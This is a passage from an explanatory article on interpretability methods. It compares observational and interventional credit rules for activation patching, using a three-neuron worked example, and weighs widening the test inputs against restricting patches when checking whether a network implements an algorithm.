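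*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial and reports results under both rules.

A claim that a network implements an algorithm is about the model, which favours the interventional side. We can see what this implies for patching by treating the three hidden neurons as features. On an input of 5, when the average input is 1, the output is 4 above average:

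| Rule | Credit to h1 | Credit to h2 | Credit to h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Interventional | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The observational rule gives h1 half the credit, although the output doesn't depend on it. The interventional rule gives all the credit to h3. It relies on unnatural combinations, such as (1, 0, 5), but each number in them occurs naturally. Unlike the misleading patch, it never sets h2 to 2.

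This suggests a compromise for patching, which is to allow unnatural combinations as long as each part has a value it takes naturally. However, the result then depends on how we divide the state into parts. If we describe the first two neurons by their sum and difference, as Wu and colleagues did, the interventional credits are 4, −4 and 4, and the combined direction gets as much credit as h3. Unlike a set of features such as age and income, a hidden layer doesn't come already divided into parts. The compromise would also allow the state (1, 1) in the XNOR network.

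### Widening the inputs or restricting the patches

A tester can often avoid an unnatural patch by widening the range of inputs the claim covers. If a network processes forms that list both age and date of birth, she can include forms on which the two disagree. A patch that changes only the age may then produce a state that one of these forms also produces.

Researchers can generate the new inputs, as Grant and colleagues did for the price task, instead of taking them from an existing dataset. Redwood Research notes that generating inputs with the required properties could let causal scrubbing test more hypotheses.

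But widening the range of inputs also changes the claim being tested. Training may not have prepared the network for contradictory forms, so the tester should first run it on them without patching, as with the unfamiliar names earlier. Some states, such as (1, 1), will still be out of reach because no input produces them.

Restricting the patches limits the claim to honest forms, but then she can conclude only that the network uses age, date of birth or both. Widening the set of inputs is better if the network could plausibly receive the new ones and handles them sensibly. If no such inputs separate the two features, she can accept the weaker conclusion or use an unnatural patch and check what it does to the later layers.
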